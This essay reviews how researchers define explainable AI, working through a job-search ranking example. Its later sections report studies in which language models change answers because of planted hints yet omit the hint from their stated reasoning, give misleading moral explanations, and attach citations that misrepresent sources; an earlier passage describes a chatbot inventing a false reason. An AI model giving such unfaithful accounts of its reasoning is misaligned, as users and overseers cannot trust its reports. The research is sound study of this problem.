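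Researchers use *why* and *how* in different senses, so two definitions that both require telling users "why" may require quite different explanations. According to Nunes and Jannach's *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, a *why* question in early expert systems was about why the system was asking the user for some input, and a *how* question was about how it had reached a conclusion. In Liao and colleagues' scheme, a *why* question is about a particular conclusion, and a *how* question is about the system's overall logic.

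To check their categories, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and related staff at IBM about what users of their AI products wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. Another 22, such as a request for the summary of an article, didn't apply to AI products in general. The remaining 24 led them to add five more forms of question.

Users often wanted to know about the limits of the training data, including its size, biases and whether important groups were missing. These questions tended to come up when people first started using a product, and became more specific later. One designer said that users were also unsure what to do with an output and how to fit it into their other work. Explaining the model would not help much with that.

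About 69% of the products already described their data or algorithm, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions.

This is indirect evidence about what users ask, because the designers were reporting other people's questions. The designers also all worked for one company, and most of their products supported analysis or decisions. The study also predates the spread of chatbots built on large language models. A chatbot user may want to know which document a claim came from, and none of the nine categories clearly covers that.

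Answering some questions may also help users more than answering others. In an experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, answers to *why* and *why not* questions improved people's understanding of a context-aware system and their trust in it, while answers to *what if* and *how to* questions brought little improvement.

### Contrasts and selected causes

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Tim Miller reviewed social science research on how people explain things to each other. As Liao and colleagues summarise his argument, human explanations are contrastive, meaning they compare what happened with something that didn't. They are also selective, often giving only one or two of very many causes.

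The choice of contrast can change which cause seems most important. In the table above, which compares Ana's vacancy with the average one, the largest drawback is skill match. But Ana wants to know why her vacancy isn't on the first page. Suppose the last vacancy on that page requires ten skills, of which she has six. Its advert is six days old, the job is 20 km away, and its popularity is 0.5. It scores 24 points for skills, 24 for recency, 12 for closeness and 5 for popularity, or 65 in total. Compared with this vacancy, Ana's scores 3 points higher on recency and 1 higher on popularity, but 4 lower on skills and 8 lower on closeness, so the largest drawback is now distance.

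Both attributions are correct. But a site that tells Ana "your skills counted most against this job" has answered a question about the average vacancy, which she didn't ask. This problem is probably common, because designers have often left out the contrast. Nunes and Jannach found that most of the explanations they reviewed discussed only the recommended option, and they cite just five approaches that compared it with one or more others.

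A contrast also makes it easier to select causes. A friend explaining the ranking to Ana might say, "It's twice as far away as the last job on the first page." This leaves out the other three inputs but loses almost nothing, because their differences (−4, +3 and +1) cancel out and the distance accounts for the whole eight-point gap.

Selecting a cause is harder when the comparison is with the average vacancy, because either skills or distance alone would more than account for the four-point gap. Miller also notes that people focus on what is abnormal, which would favour distance here, since it is 0.3 from the average and skill match is only 0.2 from it. But skill match lowers the score more. A designer therefore has to choose between the most unusual cause and the most influential one, or mention both.

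Selection also gives companies a chance to mislead people. The site could truthfully tell Ana that the vacancy scored well because the advert is new and popular, but this doesn't help explain why it is not on the first page. A sensible test is whether the selected causes account for most of the difference the person asked about. Distance easily passes this test, but recency and popularity fail because they raised the vacancy's score.

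The person may already know the cause, even if it is well chosen. Ana can see on the advert that the job is 40 km away, but she may not know how much weight the site gives to distance, so the useful part of the explanation is the eight points.

### What systems have told people

Nunes and Jannach recorded what existing systems showed their users. They found 17 types of information in 190 proposed techniques and tools, and sorted these types into four groups. The table shows how often each group occurred, and one approach could count more than once. The examples are invented.

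| Group | Occurrences | Most common type | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision process | 145 | Trace of the reasoning steps (104) | "Skills 20, recency 27, closeness 4, popularity 6" |
| Options and their features | 44 | Decisive features (25) | "This job is 40 km away" |
| User's preferences and inputs | 40 | Decisive inputs (29) | "You searched for part-time work" |
| Background information | 29 | Knowledge about related users (11) | "Two of your contacts saved this job" |

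More than half of the approaches displayed a reasoning trace, largely because this was the usual method in early expert systems, which ran on rules and could list the ones they had used. That is a good reason for an engineer to choose a trace, but it is little evidence of whether users need one.

Nunes and Jannach write that explanations of why an option suits the user soon proved more helpful than traces, but the evidence they summarise is more mixed. In one study, people found a justification more persuasive than a trace or an account of the system's strategy. In another, the trace was more effective and useful than the other two. The best content seems to depend on the aim, and Nunes and Jannach conclude that what to show to whom cannot be settled from existing studies, because the explanations compared differed in too many ways at once.

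The reviewers nevertheless recommend more research on explanations that don't depend on the underlying algorithm, which only 11 of the studies they reviewed had proposed. Designers could reuse such explanations across systems, and companies could keep their methods confidential. The reviewers make an exception for systems that make decisions about individuals without human involvement, where people may have a legal right to something more transparent.

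This recommendation favours insights over causal facts, but the two are not always separable. One designer in Liao and colleagues' study worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. For its users, the cause of a delay was itself the insight, because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. Another designer, whose product supported doctors, said that they wanted "more discussions about the output, rather than how you get there". A fact becomes an insight when someone can use it, which depends on the person as well as the fact.

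### Source, depth and scope

The three-dimensional scheme in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) covers whether an explanation is true, which a list of questions or content types does not show. The paper's complaints about gaps in the literature describe the field as it was in 2018.

*Source* is where the information in an explanation comes from. An *introspective* explanation comes from the process that produced the decision. A *post-hoc rationalisation* comes from something else, such as a second system that observes the behaviour of the system that made the decision. Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations can fit a decision, but only one matches the process that produced it.

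An outsider could easily infer the wrong formula from scores like Ana's. Suppose a researcher knows the inputs for her vacancy and the average one, and their scores of 57 and 61, but not how the site calculates them. The formula 10 × recency + 45 × closeness + 65 × popularity gives the same two scores but ignores skills. The researcher could discover the mistake by checking the last vacancy on the first page, which scores 65 on the site but 67.5 with this formula. If the researcher knew that the site used a weighted sum of four inputs, four suitably different vacancies would be enough to find the weights. So few tests would not be enough for a large neural network.

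Explanations differ in *depth*. *Attribute* explanations cover how the system used its inputs, while *model* explanations also cover how training and background knowledge produced the model. The scheme further divides attribute explanations into those that identify which inputs mattered ("skills and distance") and those that describe how they mattered ("each extra skill adds four points"). A model explanation would add that distance has its present weight because of the click records. In Sheh and Monteath's example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know which parts of the image caused the error, and also what in its training was responsible, because this might show where else it would make the same mistake.

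An explanation's *scope* is either *justification*, which concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, or *teaching*, which helps people understand the system more generally. In the ISO/IEC draft, justification has a different meaning and need not reflect what affected the decision.

These categories are not clear-cut. Sheh and Monteath treat "How much would an input have to change to alter the decision?" as a request for teaching. But Ana could ask this about one vacancy, and the answer would then be a justification. The paper also swaps the terms "depth" and "scope" when it discusses legal compliance.

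Its advice about source is more controversial. Sheh and Monteath want introspective explanations for investigating accidents and checking compliance. For ordinary users, they suggest that an explanation people are likely to accept may be better than a true one, as long as it plausibly fits the behaviour they will see. That might be harmless when a service robot explains why it took the long way round a building. But on the job-search site, it could excuse the chatbot's false claim that the employer wanted more experience, since Ana might easily accept that claim and it might fit most of the rankings she sees.

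An introspective explanation can also be useless, as a printout of a neural network's parameters would be. If a decision depends on whether one quantity is larger than another, a common kind of decision tree can only approximate the comparison with a long series of if-then rules, which Sheh and Monteath consider no more informative to a person than a neural network's weights. Both the printout and the rules would count as explanations under a definition that requires only a description of the system's inner workings.

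### Can "everything" define the content?

The broad view avoids these choices by including whatever helps. Liao and colleagues use a version of it in which explainability covers everything that makes models "transparent and understandable", including information about data and performance. This led them to include questions that a narrower view would have missed. The broad view is a reasonable way to define what XAI researchers study, but it works much less well as a description of what an explanation contains.

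Taken literally, "everything that makes AI more understandable" includes larger type, a quiet room and a course in statistics. Limiting the definition to information about the system would exclude these but still include the weights, the attributions, every counterfactual and the click records. Each of these could help Ana understand something, but an explanation that contained all of them might not, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people can miss errors when they have too much information to deal with.

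*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as providing "appropriate information to help users understand the AI". The word "appropriate" is an improvement because it lets designers leave things out. But the description still defines the content by its effect and gives no criteria for what counts as appropriate.

A more exact definition, in Zhang and colleagues' appendix, requires enough information for the user "to be able to reconstruct" why the system made a prediction. For the formula, the four weights and Ana's four inputs would be enough, and she could check the answer with a calculator. For a large neural network, the standard is impossible for a person to meet if the reconstruction must be exact, and too vague if it can be approximate.

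It is more practical to define an explanation's content as accurate information about the system that answers a particular question someone has about it. If Ana asks why the vacancy isn't on the first page, the answer should include the difference in distance. The weights alone don't answer her question, because they are the same for every vacancy. If the auditor asks why distance counts so much, the answer should include the click records but not Ana's commute. A designer can also check content defined this way before testing it on users, which is impossible if the content is whatever turns out to help them.

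Its main weakness is that people can only ask about things that occur to them. Ana is unlikely to ask whether most of the clicks came from city users, although this affects every ranking she sees. Designers and auditors would have to raise some questions for users, and the broad view helps by encouraging them to look beyond the model and its inputs.

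## How is an explanation given?

Researchers use "how" in two senses. In definitions, it usually refers to an act, as when a system reveals, describes or presents something. In research on interface design, it refers to a medium, such as a sentence, a bar chart or a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two senses and argue that discussions of media often overlook the act.

Definitions use few verbs for explaining, but the choice of verb can change what counts as an explanation. If the job-search site reveals why it ranked a vacancy low, the reason it gives must actually have lowered the ranking. To present a reason, the site only has to display one. "Describe" is between the two, because a description has to be about the ranking but can be wrong. When the chatbot told Ana that the employer wanted more experience, it presented a reason without revealing one.

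A company could therefore satisfy a definition based on "present" without knowing how its own model works, and its users might not object. Chromik and Butz's review of explanation interfaces, *Human-XAI Interaction* (2021), cites work by Eiband and colleagues in which even empty explanations made people feel that they understood.

### Text, charts, video and voice

Of the 100 articles that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 85 described the design of their explanations. Interactive explanations, which participants could adjust, query or manipulate, appeared in 44 articles. Static ones, such as screenshots or prepared text, appeared in 42, and one article used both kinds. Most explanations used text, graphics or both. Three studies used video, and one used voice, through smart glasses. Dashboards were by far the most common interactive interface, with 21 examples.

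These numbers show what researchers chose to build, which may not be what works best. Screenshots are much quicker to make than working interactive systems, and easier to control in an experiment because every participant sees the same thing.

The medium affects how much an explanation can contain. A bar chart would let Ana compare all four numbers in the feature attribution for her new vacancy at a glance. If a voice assistant read them out, she might forget the first before she heard the last, so a single sentence about the distance would probably help her more.

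Visual explanations may also need text. Chromik and Butz describe a study in which Das and colleagues gave chess players feedback on the moves they were considering. Players improved when the system highlighted squares and explained its reasoning in text, but not when it only highlighted squares. But the text also gave players extra information, so the improvement may have come from the content rather than the medium.

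### What people can do with an explanation

A static explanation stays the same whatever the recipient does. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), a review of 48 user studies, sorts the alternatives into three types. With a *selective* explanation, people choose what to look at, for example by clicking on "distance" to see more detail. With a *mutable* one, they change something and see what happens, as Ana could if she had a slider for the length of her commute that updated the ranking. A *dialogic* explanation involves an exchange of questions and answers.

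The review found that interactive explanations seemed more useful to people and improved how well people and AI performed together, but took more time. Results conflicted on whether they were more tiring to use and whether they made people overconfident. Chromik and Butz report a similar trade-off in a study by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants could change university applicants' details and see how a model's admission predictions changed. The participants understood the model better but needed more time.

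"Interaction" can mean more than clicking and typing. Chromik and Butz analysed 91 publications and applied seven concepts of interaction to them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Interaction as | Purpose | On the job-search site |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Give people an accurate or complete account | A chart shows Ana the four inputs behind a score |
| Dialogue | Let people build up understanding step by step | Ana asks why a job is so low, then what would happen if she could drive further |
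| Control | Bring the system's behaviour closer to what someone wants | An engineer sees how much distance counts and reduces its weight |
| Experience | Manage people's expectations and preferences | A note tells Ana how often the first page suits people like her |
| Optimal behaviour | Help people act sensibly without fully understanding the system | A warning marks scores that are unreliable for rural jobs |
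| Tool use | Help people learn about the subject itself | The recruiter learns which wording attracts applicants |
| Embodied action | Let a person and a system work towards a shared goal | Ana and an AI agent plan her applications and correct each other |

Some of these purposes don't require an interactive interface, and most publications in the transmission category used a static one. Only four publications were in the dialogue category, but the search took place in December 2020, before today's chatbots were available.

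Chromik and Butz also recommend *progressive disclosure*, in which a system starts with a short explanation and gives details only on request. Ana might first see "far from your home", with a "Why?" button that opens the chart of points. This is a sensible compromise between telling her too little and overwhelming her, as long as the short version is not misleading by itself.

### Does conversation help?

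The case for dialogue is that one explanation rarely answers everything a person wants to know. A dashboard also requires users to work out which chart answers their question, whereas in a conversation Ana can ask hers directly. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) points out that finding the right chart is hard for people without training in machine learning.

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), practitioners strongly wanted interactive explanations, and several were enthusiastic about conversational ones. But they also worried about whether explanations were correct, and 24 out of 26 considered it important to have reliable measures of accuracy, which a chat interface does not provide.

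Experiments comparing conversations with other formats have had mixed results. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people who used a conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more than people who used a dashboard, but both groups relied on the system too much.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) measured performance more directly. They trained a model on too little data so that it would make obvious mistakes, such as predicting that more people would rent bicycles in high winds. Forty-two participants saw its predictions, along with charts of how each input affected them. Some could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. After practising with feedback, participants predicted rentals for new cases without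 the chatbot or the list. Their predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model. They also answered 48% of questions about the model correctly, when guessing would have given 20%.

The chatbot made no detectable difference to any of this. A sample of 42 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants made little use of either kind of help. Both groups also had the charts and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of these helped them beat the model.

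A third experiment, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), compared two ways of presenting explanations from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. Participants rated the conversational explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), but were slightly less accurate with them and less willing to stick to their own judgement when they should have.

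Conversation seems to make explanations easier to use without reliably improving what people do with them, but the evidence is still limited. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* cites a review that found few comparisons between conversational and non-conversational explanations. It also describes a study in which 30 healthcare professionals said a conversational system helped them understand its assessments of diabetes risk. The study did not compare the system with a dashboard offering the same explanations.

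### Systems that write their own explanations

In the chatbots tested above, the conversation was about a separate prediction model. A language model can also write a *self-explanation*, an account of its own output or reasoning. It may write this before its answer, as chain-of-thought, or afterwards, when someone asks for a reason.

Suppose the job-search site replaces its scoring formula with a language model, which reads Ana's profile and recommends a warehouse job over a bookkeeping job. When she asks why, it writes, "The warehouse job is a better match for your experience." This format works well because the answer is short and clear and Ana can ask follow-up questions, but the answer may not reveal anything about how the model chose.

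There are good reasons to doubt a language model's explanation of its own answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. A model generates its explanation as text, just as it generated the answer, without any record of the earlier process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

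### Planting a hint

Researchers often test the faithfulness of self-explanations by planting a hint. On the job-search site, an engineer could do this in four steps:

1. Ask the model to choose between the two jobs, and record that it picks the bookkeeping job.
2. Add the words "staff pick" to the warehouse advert and ask again.
3. Check whether the model now picks the warehouse job. If it does, the label probably made the difference.
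4. Read the model's stated reasoning to see whether it mentions the label.

If the model writes only that the warehouse job better matches Ana's experience, its explanation leaves out something that changed the answer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this method in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Training the models to get correct answers improved these rates only modestly before progress stalled.

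Young repeated the test on 12 models that were more recent or comparable and whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One kind was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Two automated methods then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. One used a Claude model, and the other searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models. The table shows six of the models and the overall result, rounded to whole percentages.

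| Model | Acknowledged the hint (Claude as judge) | Acknowledged the hint (keywords and three judges) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |
| All 12 models | 70% | 83% |

The method of judging affects the results a lot. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1's rate was also almost twice as high as in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient and the model may have changed in the meantime. These percentages are therefore not fixed properties of the models.

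The differences between hints are more informative, since they come from the same models and judge. By the Claude judge's count, models acknowledged a hint about their own earlier answer in 35.5% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access in 79.4%. Model size made little difference.

Young also used a rougher keyword search to compare the models' reasoning with their final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but "systematically suppress" it in their answers. That goes further than the evidence, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer can leave out reasons without hiding them. Still, someone who saw only the answer usually couldn't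 have known that the hint mattered.

A hint test can show that an explanation left something out, but not that the rest is true. For example, a model that mentions the "staff pick" label might still give an invented account of how it weighed Ana's skills.

### Readable reasoning

Written reasoning can also mislead people about which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step by stopping a model after it, letting the model finish the problem 50 times, and counting how often it reached the same final answer. If the count rises sharply after a step, that step was important.

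In one geometry problem, the model wrote two very similar remarks that it might have made an error. The first did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read such texts could identify the important steps better than a simple baseline but still missed many. Most of these tests used small models on mathematics problems, so the result may not apply to every kind of reasoning. It does show that people can follow every sentence of a model's reasoning and still not know what determined the answer.

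Sometimes a model has settled on an answer long before its text shows this. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it runs. On easy questions that mostly required recalling a fact, they could predict the answer far earlier than a monitor that only read the text. On difficult science questions, the written reasoning more often tracked a real change in which answer the model favored. Chain-of-thought may therefore reveal very little about how a model answered an easy question, even if it reveals a lot about how the model solved a hard one.

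### Explanations that help people predict

A faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do next. If the model recommended a warehouse job to Ana because it is close to her home, it should be less likely to recommend the same job if it were 40 km away. Researchers can check this without looking inside the model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two details, such as age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

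The researchers calculated the share of the predictor's possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it. The explanation has corrected 9 of the 30 mistakes in every 100 guesses, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to about 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence against the view that self-explanations are only plausible stories, because a stronger model should be able to write one at least as plausible.

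But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

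An explanation can also predict a model's choices well without describing how the model makes them. If the job-search model favoured certain postcodes, "I prefer jobs near your home" would predict most of its choices, because nearby jobs tend to share a postcode. The explanation would fail for a job just across the postcode boundary, and an auditor looking for discrimination between neighbourhoods would need to know whether the model used postcode or distance.

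Researchers can find such cases by editing the input and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that does this for unexpected behaviour. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that picked a random whole number. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and minimum. Given 10 and 2, the code would return a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually wrote that the range was 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names probably caused the mistakes.

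Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that interpret a model's activations. An AI agent given any of these tools was no better at predicting which edits would change the model's behaviour than one that just read the conversation. A method that looks inside a model doesn't necessarily reveal more than one that only changes the model's inputs.

These experiments have limits too. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because someone removed a comma. Running each version 30 times deals with the first problem but not the second. A model may also keep the same answer after researchers delete the words it cited, because it can rely on what it learned in training.

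### Citations in AI search

AI search engines often explain their answers by linking sentences to web pages. If Ana asks whether bookkeepers need a qualification, the engine may write that they usually don't and cite a careers website. The link points her to evidence that the sentence is true, but it doesn't describe how the model arrived at the sentence.

Ana can open the page to check whether it supports the sentence. It is much harder to determine whether the engine used the page, since the model may have learned the answer in training and attached a suitable link. A citation can therefore support an answer and still be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents where the answer came from.

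In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of four AI search engines. On average, the cited pages fully supported only about 52% of the sentences, and about 75% of the citations supported their sentence. These two measures can differ widely. For example, if an answer has ten sentences and one good citation, nine sentences have no support even though every citation is sound. They also found that answers which seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so people can't judge the sources by how good the answer sounds. AI search has changed a lot since then, so these percentages may not describe current systems.

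### Explanation or argument?

One interpretation is that self-explanations do not explain the model at all. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that chain-of-thought is a "verbal product" that the model generates after, alongside or only partly through the computations that lead to the answer, and not the model's own reasoning. On this view, models would be expected to leave out hints, because the text does not report what happened inside them.

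Other studies give reasons to prefer separate methods. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) looked at models that decide whether two records refer to the same thing, such as one product listed in two shops. Their self-explanations were fluent and needed little computation, but they were not very faithful. Post-hoc methods were considerably more reliable, though they needed much more computation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes that would alter their own decisions, but one way of prompting made the explanations both more like human ones and less faithful.

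The other reading is that self-explanations are useful as arguments, whether or not they show how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people treat them this way and judge the arguments for themselves. For example, a medical system could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives some support for presenting both sides. It found that ordinary explanations persuaded people to accept right and wrong answers alike, and that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

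Herrewijnen and colleagues don't hold this second view consistently. They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which would rule out acting on most arguments whose origin nobody has checked. That seems too strict. If the model's explanation is that the warehouse job requires a forklift licence, Ana can check the advert. If the job does require one, she has a good reason not to apply, even if the licence played no part in the model's choice.

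The first reading is also too sweeping, because Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations often contain information about what a model will do. Anthropic similarly describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of the model's later behaviour. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns what the model does next, which is easier to check than what happened inside the model.

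A self-explanation can be valuable if it draws Ana's attention to claims about the job that she can check, such as its location, hours and requirements. But she can't check a claim about the model, such as "Your age made no difference." To test that, someone has to change her age in the input, run the model many times and count how often the recommendation changes.

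## Can the dimensions be combined into one definition?

Researchers have combined most of the dimensions into formal definitions, but these don't specify the audience, the goal and several other details. Someone has to fill in those details before using a definition to judge whether a system is explainable. Researchers also disagree about the rest of the wording, especially about whether an explanation has to be correct.

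### Schemes that ask similar questions

Several other frameworks divide explainability differently from Zhang and colleagues' five questions. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, ask why, who, what, when and how. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, asks what, why, how and where. He takes these questions from David Marr's levels of analysis, a 1982 scheme for explaining brains and other systems that process information. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asks about an explanation's topic, stakeholder, instrument and goal. XAIR, a framework for explanations in augmented reality, uses the questions when, what and how.

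The table shows what each question means in each scheme.

| Question | Zhang and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Richardson | Zednik | Buchholz | XAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | The object or stage to explain | – | The hardware that runs each step | – | – |
| Why | The purpose of explaining | How much the system needs explanations | The pattern in the world that the system has picked up | The goal | – |
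| To whom | The audience | Ordinary users, experts or outsiders | Roles, each matched to a question | The stakeholder | – |
| What | The content | The method that produces the explanation | The output for each input | The topic, or thing explained | The content |
| How | The act of conveying it | The measures of success | The steps between input and output | The instrument, or method | The presentation |
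| When | – | Before, during or after the task | – | – | The timing |

Only "to whom" means much the same thing in every scheme. Suppose four designers, each using a different scheme, agreed completely about the ranking and asked "what?" about the new vacancy that didn't appear on Ana's first page. They could still give four different answers. Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the answer would be the distance, and under Buchholz's, it would be the vacancy's position. Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's, it might be a tool that calculates feature attributions, and under Zednik's, a score of 57 for that search.

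Zednik's "why" is the most unusual. He illustrates it with a story, probably untrue, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. It had learned to recognise the weather instead, because all the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one. A list of the network's correct answers would describe what it did, but someone would have to notice the difference in weather to explain why. In the job-search example, the answer to Zednik's "why" is that people in cities rarely clicked on distant vacancies. Zhang and colleagues would probably put this under *where*, because it concerns the data stage.

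Zednik then matches the questions to Tomsett and colleagues' roles. A bank clerk who enters loan applications needs to know what the system does, including which date format it accepts. Senior staff need to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk, which Zednik counts as part of "why". Applicants and auditors mostly ask why too, while the system's creators also ask how and where. Other people occasionally ask where, for example to learn which country's laws protect their data.

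### How the answers depend on each other

Rosenfeld and Richardson call their questions "intertwined" and warn against assuming that a designer can answer each one separately. In Buchholz's account of how they are connected, the topic and the stakeholder together determine an *epistemic end*, a change in what someone knows or understands. The goal is what that change is for, and the instrument is a means of bringing it about. People ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers the end, so they can't sensibly choose the *how* until they have settled the *what*, *to whom* and *why*.

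The goal matters because a counterfactual explanation can suit one goal but not another, even when the recipient and topic stay the same. According to Buchholz, counterfactuals seem suitable for helping a rejected loan applicant identify and contest a bad decision. But critics argue that they are a poor guide to getting a loan later, because they ignore causal relationships outside the model. Ana had a similar problem, since the advert would have been out of date by the time she learned the missing skills.

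Buchholz's objection to Zednik's framework is that one stakeholder can want several explanations. A loan applicant who is interested in machine learning may ask both why the bank rejected her and how the system works internally. Zednik accepts that two people in the same role may differ, but sets this aside. Buchholz's objection is harder to set aside because it applies even to a single person. A designer who knows only that the applicant is a decision-subject can't tell which question to answer.

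His own rule has two weaknesses. Under it, designers should use the methods that work, but they may not know which ones do. Haag's combined studies, for example, found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example. The rule also leaves out the drawbacks of using a method. Buchholz accepts that privacy or trade secrets may prevent people from adopting an instrument, but says they still ought to in principle. By this reasoning, the job-search site ought in principle to show Ana other users' click histories if these would help her understand her results. It would be more reasonable to weigh the benefit to her against the harm to them.

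### Timing, the explainer and correctness

Zhang and colleagues' five questions leave out when an explanation comes, who or what gives it, and whether it is correct.

The same explanation can be more or less useful depending on when it is given. If the site told Ana before she searched that it favours nearby jobs, she could look beyond the first page, but if it told her only after she complained, she might already have missed a deadline. Timing can also affect safety. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reported concerns that explanations could distract people in critical situations.

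The explainer could be the site's chatbot, an employee or a separate tool run by an outsider. The site's owner has full access to the model but may not want to reveal that the site promotes vacancies from employers who pay. An outsider has less reason to hide this but may see only the rankings. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of research on systems that adapt themselves, specifies both the explainer and the timing by defining self-explainability as a system's ability to generate explanations of its behaviour while it is running. Only 24 of the 105 studies it covers meet this definition, and only 56 define explainability, even implicitly.

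Many researchers treat correctness as a quality that an explanation can lack. Rosenfeld and Richardson define faithfulness separately from explainability and allow justifications that are not faithful. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) similarly suggests that engineers could investigate how to verify that explanations are accurate enough. Separating correctness from explainability lets researchers study inaccurate explanations, but it also lets a company call its system explainable before anyone has checked whether its explanations are correct.

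### Formal definitions

Several formal definitions come from software engineers, who treat explainability as a *non-functional requirement*, meaning a quality a system should have, such as security or speed, rather than a task it performs. Engineers need a definition they can turn into a testable specification. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and combines them.

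| Definition | What the explanation must do | Who or what explains | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues (2019) | Make any representative of a group understand | Any suitable means | The respect in which they understand it |
| Chazette and colleagues (2021) | Enable an addressee to understand | An "entity" | A named place for the explainer |
| Bersani and colleagues (2023) | Make something interpretable by a group | The system itself | Levels of explainability |
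| Schwammberger and colleagues (2024) | Make something understandable by a group | The system itself | A goal |
| Leue and colleagues (2026) | Contribute to a representative's understanding | A system, possibly a different one | Separate systems and contexts |

Köhl and colleagues require the information to make any *representative* of the group understand, meaning anyone with the knowledge and mental abilities typical of that group. If the site tells Ana only that her vacancy lost points for distance, she may understand the ranking better, but not fully. Leue and colleagues would still count this as an explanation because they require only a contribution to understanding, a phrase they take from Chazette's later doctoral thesis. They reason that people often need several exchanges before they understand something.

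Chazette and colleagues drew on 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists to define explainability relative to an aspect of the system, an addressee and a context. The aspect might be the system's reasoning, its performance or the information it has about the user. The context includes the task and the surroundings, and it can depend on the time available and the stakes.

Who may give the explanation affects which systems count as explainable. Read literally, Chazette and colleagues' definition might make the site that runs on ten simple, unpublished rules explainable to Ana, because an engineer could talk her through them. But their commentary describes explainers as systems or parts of systems, which suggests the site would not qualify. Bersani's and Schwammberger's definitions clearly exclude the site, because they require the system itself to be able to produce the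 explanation.

Leue and colleagues' synthesis has two parts. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

- **Explanation:** *E* is an explanation if it is information *I* that helps *R*, a representative of group *G*, to understand *X* in context *C*, given a goal *θ* (the Greek letter theta).
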